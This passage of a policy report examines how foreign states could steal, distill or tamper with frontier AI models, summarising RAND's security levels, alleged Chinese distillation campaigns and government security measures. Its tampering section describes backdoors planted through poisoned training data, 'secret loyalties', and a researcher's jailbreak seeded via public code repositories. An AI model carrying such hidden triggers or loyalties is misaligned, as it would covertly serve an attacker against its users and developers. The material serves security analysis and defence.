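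Chinese commentators are fairly open about this motive. Cui Fan, a professor of trade, said in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the list helps prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July regulators were asking companies how to prevent the West from acquiring star start-ups. Manus was an obvious example of such a start-up.

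Most of the evidence that China is using the draft to bargain concerns its timing. The draft came out weeks after Xi Jinping visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. Rong says the list gives China something to bargain with. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), sees the list as a response to Western countries' own sovereignty rules on technology.

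But the ministry was already consulting companies in July, so the policy can't have started with the summit. The ministry says the revision targets no particular country. The AI controls would also give Beijing little to bargain with at first, because Americans could still use Chinese models online and download published weights. Threatening to withhold future weights would give Beijing more leverage, and the licence requirement would make that threat easier to carry out.

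All three motives are probably present, with industrial policy strongest in the catalogue and the Manus case, and security strongest in the outright bans. This makes it harder to claim that China constrains AI mainly for domestic economic reasons, though "domestic" is more of a problem than "economic", because the outward measures protect an industry from foreign buyers and governments. They also barely limit what a developer may build or sell at home, so a company with only Chinese customers would be affected mainly if its founder wanted to travel or sell the business.

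## How can a foreign state obtain a frontier model, and how well are the companies defended?

A foreign state can steal a frontier model's weights, learn how its developers built it, or copy some of its abilities through distillation. It can also tamper with the model without taking it. No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but security reviews that came to light in December 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably stop a state that tried. The best-documented losses so far are know-how that an employee took and abilities that Chinese companies allegedly copied through ordinary paid services.

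### What a state would gain

A state that copied the weights of Alder, the hypothetical closed model, could run it within days, but the copy would fall behind as the developer built better models. If the state instead learned how the company trained Alder, it would have nothing to run at first but could use the methods in every model it built afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. Using these insights requires chips, data and good engineers, though a state without these resources could pass the insights to one that has them.

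Distillation requires only a customer's access, but it yields less than stealing the weights. The new model learns to imitate Alder only on the kinds of questions its trainers thought to ask, and it may do so badly.

Tampering is meant to damage the original model and doesn't give the state a copy. For example, the state might make Alder write slightly faulty software for the banks and government offices that rely on it.

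### RAND's five grades of attacker

Most discussion of how well companies protect weights uses a scale RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists. The scale grades each operation by the resources behind it, because the same spy agency may run many cheap operations and a few very expensive ones. RAND calls the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and each has a matching security level.

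| Grade | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or company insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
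| OC5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND puts insiders and syndicates in the same grade because stopping either takes a similar investment. An insider has far less money than a syndicate but starts with access to the company's systems.

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Since only a handful of companies develop frontier models, such a state could attack each company several times a year without prioritizing any of them. A company therefore needs at least SL4 to have a good chance of withstanding a leading state's routine operations.

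The budget of an OC5 operation could exceed the cost of training a leading model, but a state that can't buy enough chips may have no other way to get such a model. RAND also points out that spy agencies reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them much less than its full budget.

RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, eavesdropping, break-ins and compromised suppliers. RAND included most of them because attackers had already used them against other targets. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker. Eight routes were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

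These routes are often independent, which makes a security level hard to reach. A company can encrypt its weights and vet all its staff and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

### The distance from SL3 to SL5

At SL3, the company keeps its weights in central storage, and even authorised employees can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. It watches for disloyal insiders and pays an expert outside team to attack its systems. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so one undiscovered flaw isn't enough to expose them.

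SL4 is designed for an attacker who knows of software flaws that nobody else has found, so it requires the most important protections to be built into hardware. It also requires four independent layers of protection. One measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It relies on the model's answers being short, while its weights take up terabytes. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to extract two terabytes, but a busy service would need a much higher limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would fail and inconvenience customers.

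SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. The company must keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, supervise everyone who goes near them, and either buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own. It must accept long outages rather than relax these rules to fix a fault.

Complete isolation is hard to combine with selling a chatbot. RAND exempts the copies that serve customers from it and calls for new hardware to protect them, so the copies a company earns money from are also the hardest to secure. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Even SL5 might not stop every attacker. RAND defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of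 its attackers.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

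### Why know-how is harder to lock up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research insights in 2026, with advice from 20 experts. They list 44 routes, six of which were not in the earlier report. They added these six mainly because people can talk about an idea or glimpse it on a screen. The new routes include drawing an employee out in conversation, learning from former staff, and reading over someone's shoulder.

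The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call, whereas a terabyte of model weights could not. The experts found no clear link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company can't rely on its most important secrets being the most complicated ones.

Even amateurs can obtain insights through several routes that depend on the company's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, rather than on the attacker's skill. A company's own AI coding assistant can also leak secrets internally if it has access to the whole codebase and shows one team another team's work.

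The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At level 2 of the insight scale, teams avoid sharing sensitive work with people who don't need it. At level 3, the company labels documents by sensitivity and controls access to each compartment. At level 5, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected insights takes place at approved sites, and some staff may have to live there.

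This would be difficult for an AI laboratory, where researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly accepted that defending against states required strong, expensive protection, but they disagreed about whether the insights justified it. Specialists from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the need for measures such as soundproofed rooms, which those with intelligence backgrounds considered essential.

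### Insiders and missing weights

The clearest proven case is a theft of know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in 2022, Ding copied confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023. During that time Ding was secretly involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

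An economic espionage conviction requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government ordered it. The case therefore shows that an insider at one of the world's richest technology companies could take valuable AI secrets for China's benefit, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese intelligence can do. Ding also didn't take the weights of a frontier model.

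Outsiders may also try to pass as insiders. An October 2026 report described hackers posing as AI insiders. This approach exploits trust between colleagues, which compartmentalization can limit but not remove.

There is less public evidence of states stealing model weights. Models from Meta and Mistral have leaked, but RAND does not attribute either leak to a state. In a September 2026 warning, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling models, which is different from stealing weights. The December reviews describe weak defences rather than a known theft.

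The public record is also probably incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Sophisticated attackers often stay inside a system for years before anyone notices. Still, weak defences don't prove a theft has happened, and a state might have decided it could get most of what it wanted more cheaply by other means.

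### The distillation campaigns

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

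The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries that hid who was using them. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Much of what they sought was reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because training on it teaches a new model how to solve a problem as well as the solution.

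Moonshot allegedly used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Alibaba allegedly wanted better software engineering and customer service, and StepFun better coding and agents. MiniMax is accused of using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in its own software development and trying to trick it into behaving as a MiniMax product. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar accusation that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

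The advisory is more cautious about the Chinese state's role. It judges that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This does not mean that the government ordered them or received the results. The distinction matters less when companies publish the weights of models trained this way, because any government can then use them.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek had answered a narrower charge a year earlier, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. It said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, although the web text used in its training might have included some AI outputs.

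The Chinese government defended the companies. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance". The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The commerce ministry also argued that distillation is a normal technique and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Beijing had accused American companies of this in July, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported.

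The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objects to companies evading regional bans and breaking terms of use to do it. That objection does not apply to a company that downloads an open-weight Chinese model and distills it under its licence. Xinhua's account rejects the accusations as a whole but does not specifically address the claims about hidden accounts and intermediaries.

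### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those features are good evidence that the companies badly wanted the data, but much weaker evidence of how much it improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies could easily do.

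The amounts are small compared with the data used to train a model. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, an American company could generate ten billion for less than $50,000, although a customer would pay more. But a small set of excellent worked solutions late in training can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

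Timing weakens part of the case against DeepSeek. The advisory alleges that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models, but they can't have contributed to its original success in January 2025, when R1 startled the markets.

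According to the advisory, DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is also misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Most of the gap between $5.6 million and the real cost could therefore come from ordinary research and equipment, regardless of what DeepSeek took from American models.

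Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's efficiency at least partly to its own technical advances, and they count distillation from reasoning models among these. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies time and money, especially in teaching models to reason and write code, but they also needed capable engineers, a strong model to improve, and many chips.

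A company that uses distillation to catch up quickly can spend what it saves on original research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion that a country which distills American models can "never get ahead" would therefore hold only if its companies did nothing but copy.

Distillation is also hard to stop without harming honest customers. The agencies advise companies to look for abnormal patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil the stolen data without alerting the thief, but if a company suspects the wrong customer, a hospital or an engineering firm might receive worse answers without knowing why.

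### Tampering with a model

A state that can't steal a model may still be able to corrupt it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because the developer regularly measures the model's performance, but subversion can be much harder to find.

The crudest form of subversion is political bias, which ordinary tests would probably reveal. A more dangerous form is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write flawed software only for a certain government contractor, and testers who didn't know the trigger could examine the model for months without finding anything wrong. Banerjee and Aarne also describe secret loyalties, in which a model would pursue an attacker's interests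 on its own initiative, without a trigger. They did not think current models had the abilities this requires, but expected that they might soon.

The main way to tamper with a model is through its training data. An attacker may not need access to the company, because developers collect much of this data from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models did not require more malicious documents, so an attacker's documents become harder to find as training sets grow. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input. The experiment did not attempt the much harder task of making a frontier model write convincing but faulty code for one target.

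At least one attack has occurred outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users get past the model's safeguards. He worked alone and made the result public, whereas a state would have more resources and better reasons to keep the attack secret.

Even so, Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging models at their current level of ability. They expect this to change as AI becomes important to weapons and critical infrastructure. Governments are already creating targets by using AI. In one survey, 64 percent of American federal employees used it every day or several times a week.

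RAND's 2024 security levels measure how well a company keeps its model weights secret, and RAND deliberately left out most poisoning of training data. A company could reach SL5 and still train its next model on documents that a foreign agency had planted online. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable scale for integrity. They recommend checking the training data, testing finished models for hidden behaviour, monitoring models in use, and securing the systems that build them, but consider all four defences underdeveloped.

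### Where the companies stand now

The best recent evidence on protection against theft comes from security reviews that the *Financial Times* described on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same result. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, which would also leave them exposed to some criminals and insiders.

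These three articles retell one newspaper report, which relies on unnamed sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence. But the finding is plausible because it matches the concern of earlier critics and is consistent with what Anthropic has published about its own defences.

When Anthropic adopted ASL-3, its current main security standard, in 2025, it said the standard was not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company. Security near SL3 is therefore roughly what Anthropic set out to achieve. In its later Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets a goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, and admits that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in security and other areas.

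Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a more careful company would otherwise fall behind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI.

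This argument has some merit, since strong security slows research and a less careful rival might take the lead. But a company with weak security can also lose its lead if a foreign state steals its model and starts from the same point. The argument is therefore more convincing against measures that would nearly halt research than against those that would only make it inconvenient.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Commenting on an earlier version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic names RAND's SL4 and wants companies to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also used RAND's scale and recommended SL4 for models that can automate AI research. These recommendations for the industry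 don't show that either company's own servers would withstand an OC4 attack.

Progress reports need the same care. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Completing these tasks does not show outsiders whether an attempt to steal a model would fail. System cards, which companies publish alongside new models, don't help much more, because they mostly describe how a model behaves rather than how well the company guards it.

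RAND's security levels suggest that outside testing would provide better evidence of how well a company is defended. SL3 calls for tests by a well-funded outside team with access to the company's designs and code, and SL4 adds repeated attempts to extract the weights. A company could publish who carried out such a test, how long they had, and whether they reached the weights, without revealing how. Anthropic's policy provides for outsiders to review its risk reports, but reading a report reveals less about security than testing the defenses does.

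Critics outside the companies had reached a similar view before the December reviews. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that existing American data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. It also warned that a fairly cheap attack could disable one for months, and that many critical parts come from China. Guarding the weights would not prevent such an attack, because an attacker can destroy the power equipment without access to them.

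AI may also be making RAND's attacker grades out of date. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports a warning that one person with AI can now do what once took a state. RAND grades attackers largely by their people and money. If a model replaces most of the people, a criminal with $10,000 might carry out an operation that RAND would have placed two grades higher. SL3 defences that a company built in 2024 could then fail to stop the attackers they were meant for. Companies can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws first, but AI does little to speed up the slowest parts of SL4 and SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that may need those levels to start planning secure buildings, staff vetting and trusted suppliers now, since some of this work takes years.

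## What have governments done to protect AI systems from foreign states?

No government compared here publicly requires every frontier developer to withstand attacks by a leading foreign state. The European Union comes closest, with a binding security duty and large fines, but it largely lets developers choose which attackers to prepare for. The United States appears to give its companies the most direct help and plans strict security conditions for those that supply the Pentagon. Britain mostly offers advice. Outsiders don't know how well China protects the models in its laboratories.

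Governments can protect privately owned AI systems in several ways. They can legally require developers to secure their systems, which covers unwilling companies but works only if someone checks that they comply. They can make security a condition of selling to the government, which affects only companies that want the business. They can publish advice, which companies are free to ignore. They can also help directly, by sharing intelligence or testing a company's defences.

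| Measure | Kind | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, section 1512 | Internal rule | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and Congress |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Purchasing condition | Companies that develop, run, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Not yet clear |
| US defence act, section 6601 | Advice | The NSA, which must write it | Nobody checks companies |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Advice and direct help | Federal agencies | Nobody checks companies |
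| NSA work with AI companies | Direct help | No company, as far as is public | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | Duty | Frontier developers with over $500m in revenue | Attorney general, against the company's own plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office |
| British cyber guidance | Advice | Nobody | Nobody |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Duty | Network operators in general | Police and licensed assessors |

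### Three sections of the American defence act

Congress put its main AI security provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on defence policy, which took effect in December 2025. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all the AI the Pentagon uses, including protection against poisoned data, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy would cover a spy's attack on a model on a military network, but not a break-in to the developer's servers.

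U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) does reach AI developers, through the Pentagon's purchasing rules. It requires the defence secretary to write a security framework and change those rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework will cover source code, training data and details of training methods as well as model weights, and must give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that given to national security systems, the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and weapons.

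That tier would probably be stricter than any Californian or European rule, but it would cover only systems the Pentagon has acquired. Suppose Alder's developer sells it to the Pentagon while training a stronger successor, Hazel. The tier would protect Alder's weights and any methods the two models share. It wouldn't protect Hazel's weights until the Pentagon bought Hazel too, although a foreign state would want Hazel more.

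The Pentagon also has room to be lenient, because officials must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes a Pentagon strategy that puts speed first and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to target whatever delays AI. A rule that let researchers access model weights only from a guarded room would be an obvious target. Still, Kraus thinks the Pentagon and Congress appear to share one cautious aim, which is cybersecurity.

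Lawmakers told the Pentagon to build on its existing certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, but did not say who should inspect the contractors. Under that scheme, some companies assess themselves and others need an outside or government assessor. The Pentagon therefore already has a way to inspect AI developers, if it decides to put them in a category that requires inspection.

The section sets no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rules. Its only deadline is for a progress report to the congressional defence committees, due in mid-June 2026, 180 days after enactment. The Pentagon does not have to publish that report, so the public may not be able to use it to learn what the department had delivered by late 2026. Finished purchasing rules would be easier to spot, because they would appear in the Pentagon's public procurement regulations. In April the Congressional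 Research Service still listed implementation as a matter for Congress to oversee.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The agency must identify weaknesses specific to AI and the parts of the supply chain that would help a rival most. Companies can choose whether to work with the NSA and whether to follow the guidance. The law sets no deadline. It also lets the NSA classify the guidance, so the lack of a public document would not prove that the agency had done nothing. A start-up whose staff have no security clearances could not read a classified version.

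### Promises about distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The memorandum, which places no duties on companies, commits the government to telling American AI companies who is trying to distill their models and how. Officials will also help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

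The government kept part of the first promise in September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA published the advisory that named six Chinese companies and described their tactics.

Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to coordinate because it limits what competitors may tell one another. A developer that discovers a network of fake accounts could help its rivals by sharing the details. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. It proposes that the antitrust authorities issue a statement like their 2014 one, which said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. This is one of the easiest improvements available because it would cost little and burden nobody.

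In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the plan will frighten China's AI laboratories. This criticism is fair while officials have only promised to explore penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would go further. The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which companies had carried out such attacks. It would also have to publish a list of them and could impose sanctions. Just Security expects the assessments to reveal how much each company relies on distillation, which is not yet clear from public evidence. Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud providers, which would have to screen customers for links to the listed companies.

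In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) warns that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories and argues that officials could stop the sales under existing law. Even a developer with strong defences against distillation could have a supplier that sells similar data to a Chinese competitor.

### The NSA's help and its price

In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that tells agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the agencies' new AI policies to become contract requirements. It also notes that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. A company that lost its contracts this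 way would no longer be bound by their security conditions, even though spies would want its models just as much.

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA has classified intelligence that the companies lack, but it did not explain how it helps them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the help would stop a serious attack.

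The statement appeared to respond to reports that the NSA was restricting research. Reuters had reported that pressure from the agency led AI companies to pause work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA was considering requiring researchers to hold government security clearances for sensitive work. It was also considering limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and a right to see important code-breaking discoveries first. The NSA denied slowing technology down. DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

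The NSA has good reason to worry that someone will steal a new way to break encryption, because an employee could memorize it. Lotz reports concern that China could steal it. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could gain from learning of a weakness before anyone repairs it, while banks and hospitals that use the same encryption would want to know immediately. If the reports are right, companies that accept the NSA's protection may also face pressure to accept limits that Congress has never voted on.

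### What California and Europe require

The plan that California's SB 53 requires must cover theft or unauthorised modification of unreleased model weights by insiders or outsiders. But the law sets no standard for this part of the plan and mentions no particular attackers. A company could probably comply even if it wrote that it defends against criminals but not against foreign states that target it, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard.

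No one routinely checks the defences, either. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its plan, but would first have to find out about the violation. Redactions also leave the public with little to judge. Still, SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore the subject or quietly abandon a measure it has promised.

The European Union imposes a firmer duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which covers the data centre as well as the weights. The AI Office can ask for evidence, and companies that don't comply can be fined.

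The Act doesn't define "adequate", so its meaning depends largely on the code of practice. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The code names insiders and outside attackers who do not work for states, but it does not name foreign states. Companies must also consider "other expected threat actors", and foreign states are covered only if they fall into that group.

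The NSA has said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies, which makes it hard for a company to argue that it does not expect a state to attack it. The AI Office could use this to press signatories to plan for state attacks without changing the code, although it might have to defend that reading of the code in court. Even then, a company that names states in its security goal would not necessarily reach SL4 or SL5. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

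European regulators are also more likely to find out about a theft. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it within five days even if nobody had been hurt. California would require a report only if someone had been.

Article 55 applies to any company that offers its model in Europe, so it places a security duty on American developers that no American federal law places on all of them. But the EU can do less than the American government to help companies meet that duty, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the EU has no intelligence agency like the NSA. The AI Office can punish a company for weak defences, but it would depend on national governments for secret warnings about who is planning to attack.

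### Britain's advice

The UK has at least one frontier developer to protect, Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023 with its American counterpart and agencies from other countries. In January 2025 the government added a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. Both documents are voluntary and cover AI systems in general, so neither sets a standard for protecting the weights of frontier models from a foreign state.

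The AI Security Institute tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI. These tests can show that a model would be dangerous if stolen, and so that the developer should guard it better, but they don't establish whether a thief could steal it.

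Britain's one relevant legal power is in the National Security and Investment Act, which requires buyers of significant stakes in certain AI companies to notify the government and lets it block the deal. The government could use this power to stop a foreign state from buying a developer, as China stopped Meta from keeping Manus, but the Act doesn't protect developers from hackers. The NCSC may also help companies privately. As far as is publicly known, Britain has useful expertise but doesn't require developers to use it.

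### What is not known about China

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to grade their systems by the damage a breach would cause. Systems with higher grades face stricter rules and regular outside inspections, which the police supervise. The grades of the servers that hold DeepSeek's or Alibaba's unreleased weights are not public. It is also unclear whether inspectors look for problems specific to AI, such as a backdoor planted through the training data.

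It is also unclear whether China's security services warn AI companies about foreign operations or test their defences. The travel limits on AI staff show only that officials care about protecting know-how. Beijing has more direct power over its companies than Washington does, so it could have imposed strong protection quickly and without a public law. It may also have neglected the problem, since the companies publish many of their best models anyway. The available evidence doesn't show which is true, or whether China protects its AI better or worse than the United States does.

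### Should the state take responsibility?

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The best argument for this is that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state stole Alder and used it to attack hospitals, the developer would lose some of its lead, but the hospitals and their patients would suffer most. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

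AI companies also face attackers that no private business could be expected to defeat alone. American nuclear plants must be able to repel armed intruders, but a long-standing federal rule does not require them to prepare for attack by an enemy government, which is the state's responsibility. An army can guard a power plant from outside the fence, but a hacker or a bribed engineer works inside an AI company's own systems, where the government can do little without the company's cooperation.

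Opponents of a large government role worry about cost and recruitment. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many AI researchers at American companies are foreign nationals. If a clearance requirement forced a company to move them off its most important projects, some might leave for a rival abroad and take with them the knowledge the requirement was meant to protect.

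Exempting small firms from security rules would protect competition, but spies care about a model's value rather than its owner's revenue. A start-up with 50 employees and a frontier model would be an attractive target. Basing the rules on a model's capability and helping small firms pay for compliance would work better than exempting firms by size.

To find out which approach might work, Mitch and colleagues at RAND examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or means of enforcement. The team then designed three regimes for AI and added voluntary cooperation as a fourth option. Existing measures resemble most of these options. The table shows these measures alongside the team's ratings.

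| Option | Nearest existing measure | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | EU AI Act, Article 55 | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Section 1513 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by industry | None described here | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | NSTM-4, NSA help | Low | Low | Low |

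The ratings are informed judgements about systems that do not exist yet, and an actual measure can be weaker than its category suggests. Article 55 has the legal force of RAND's strongest option but lacks its clear requirements, which would set explicit goals for stopping state attackers and let government teams try to break in. California's law falls further short of RAND's four conditions because it requires neither a set level of security nor regular checks, and its fines are small. Voluntary American measures involve a capable agency, the NSA, but cannot force a company to act.

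Purchasing conditions look like a good compromise because Congress has already approved them and companies can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon. But that option also weakens the conditions, because a developer that earns most of its money from ordinary customers can refuse them if they are too strict. The Pentagon then loses both the model and its influence over how the company guards it. Officials who badly want the model may lower the standard to keep the supplier.

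Anthropic makes some of its commitments depend on its competitors, partly for fear of falling behind. A legal duty would address that fear better. If every frontier developer in a country has to build the same protections, none loses ground to a domestic rival, though it could still lose ground to a foreign one. A duty also lasts only as long as lawmakers maintain it. In July 2023, for example, Congress let the legal authority for the federal chemical-plant security programme expire.

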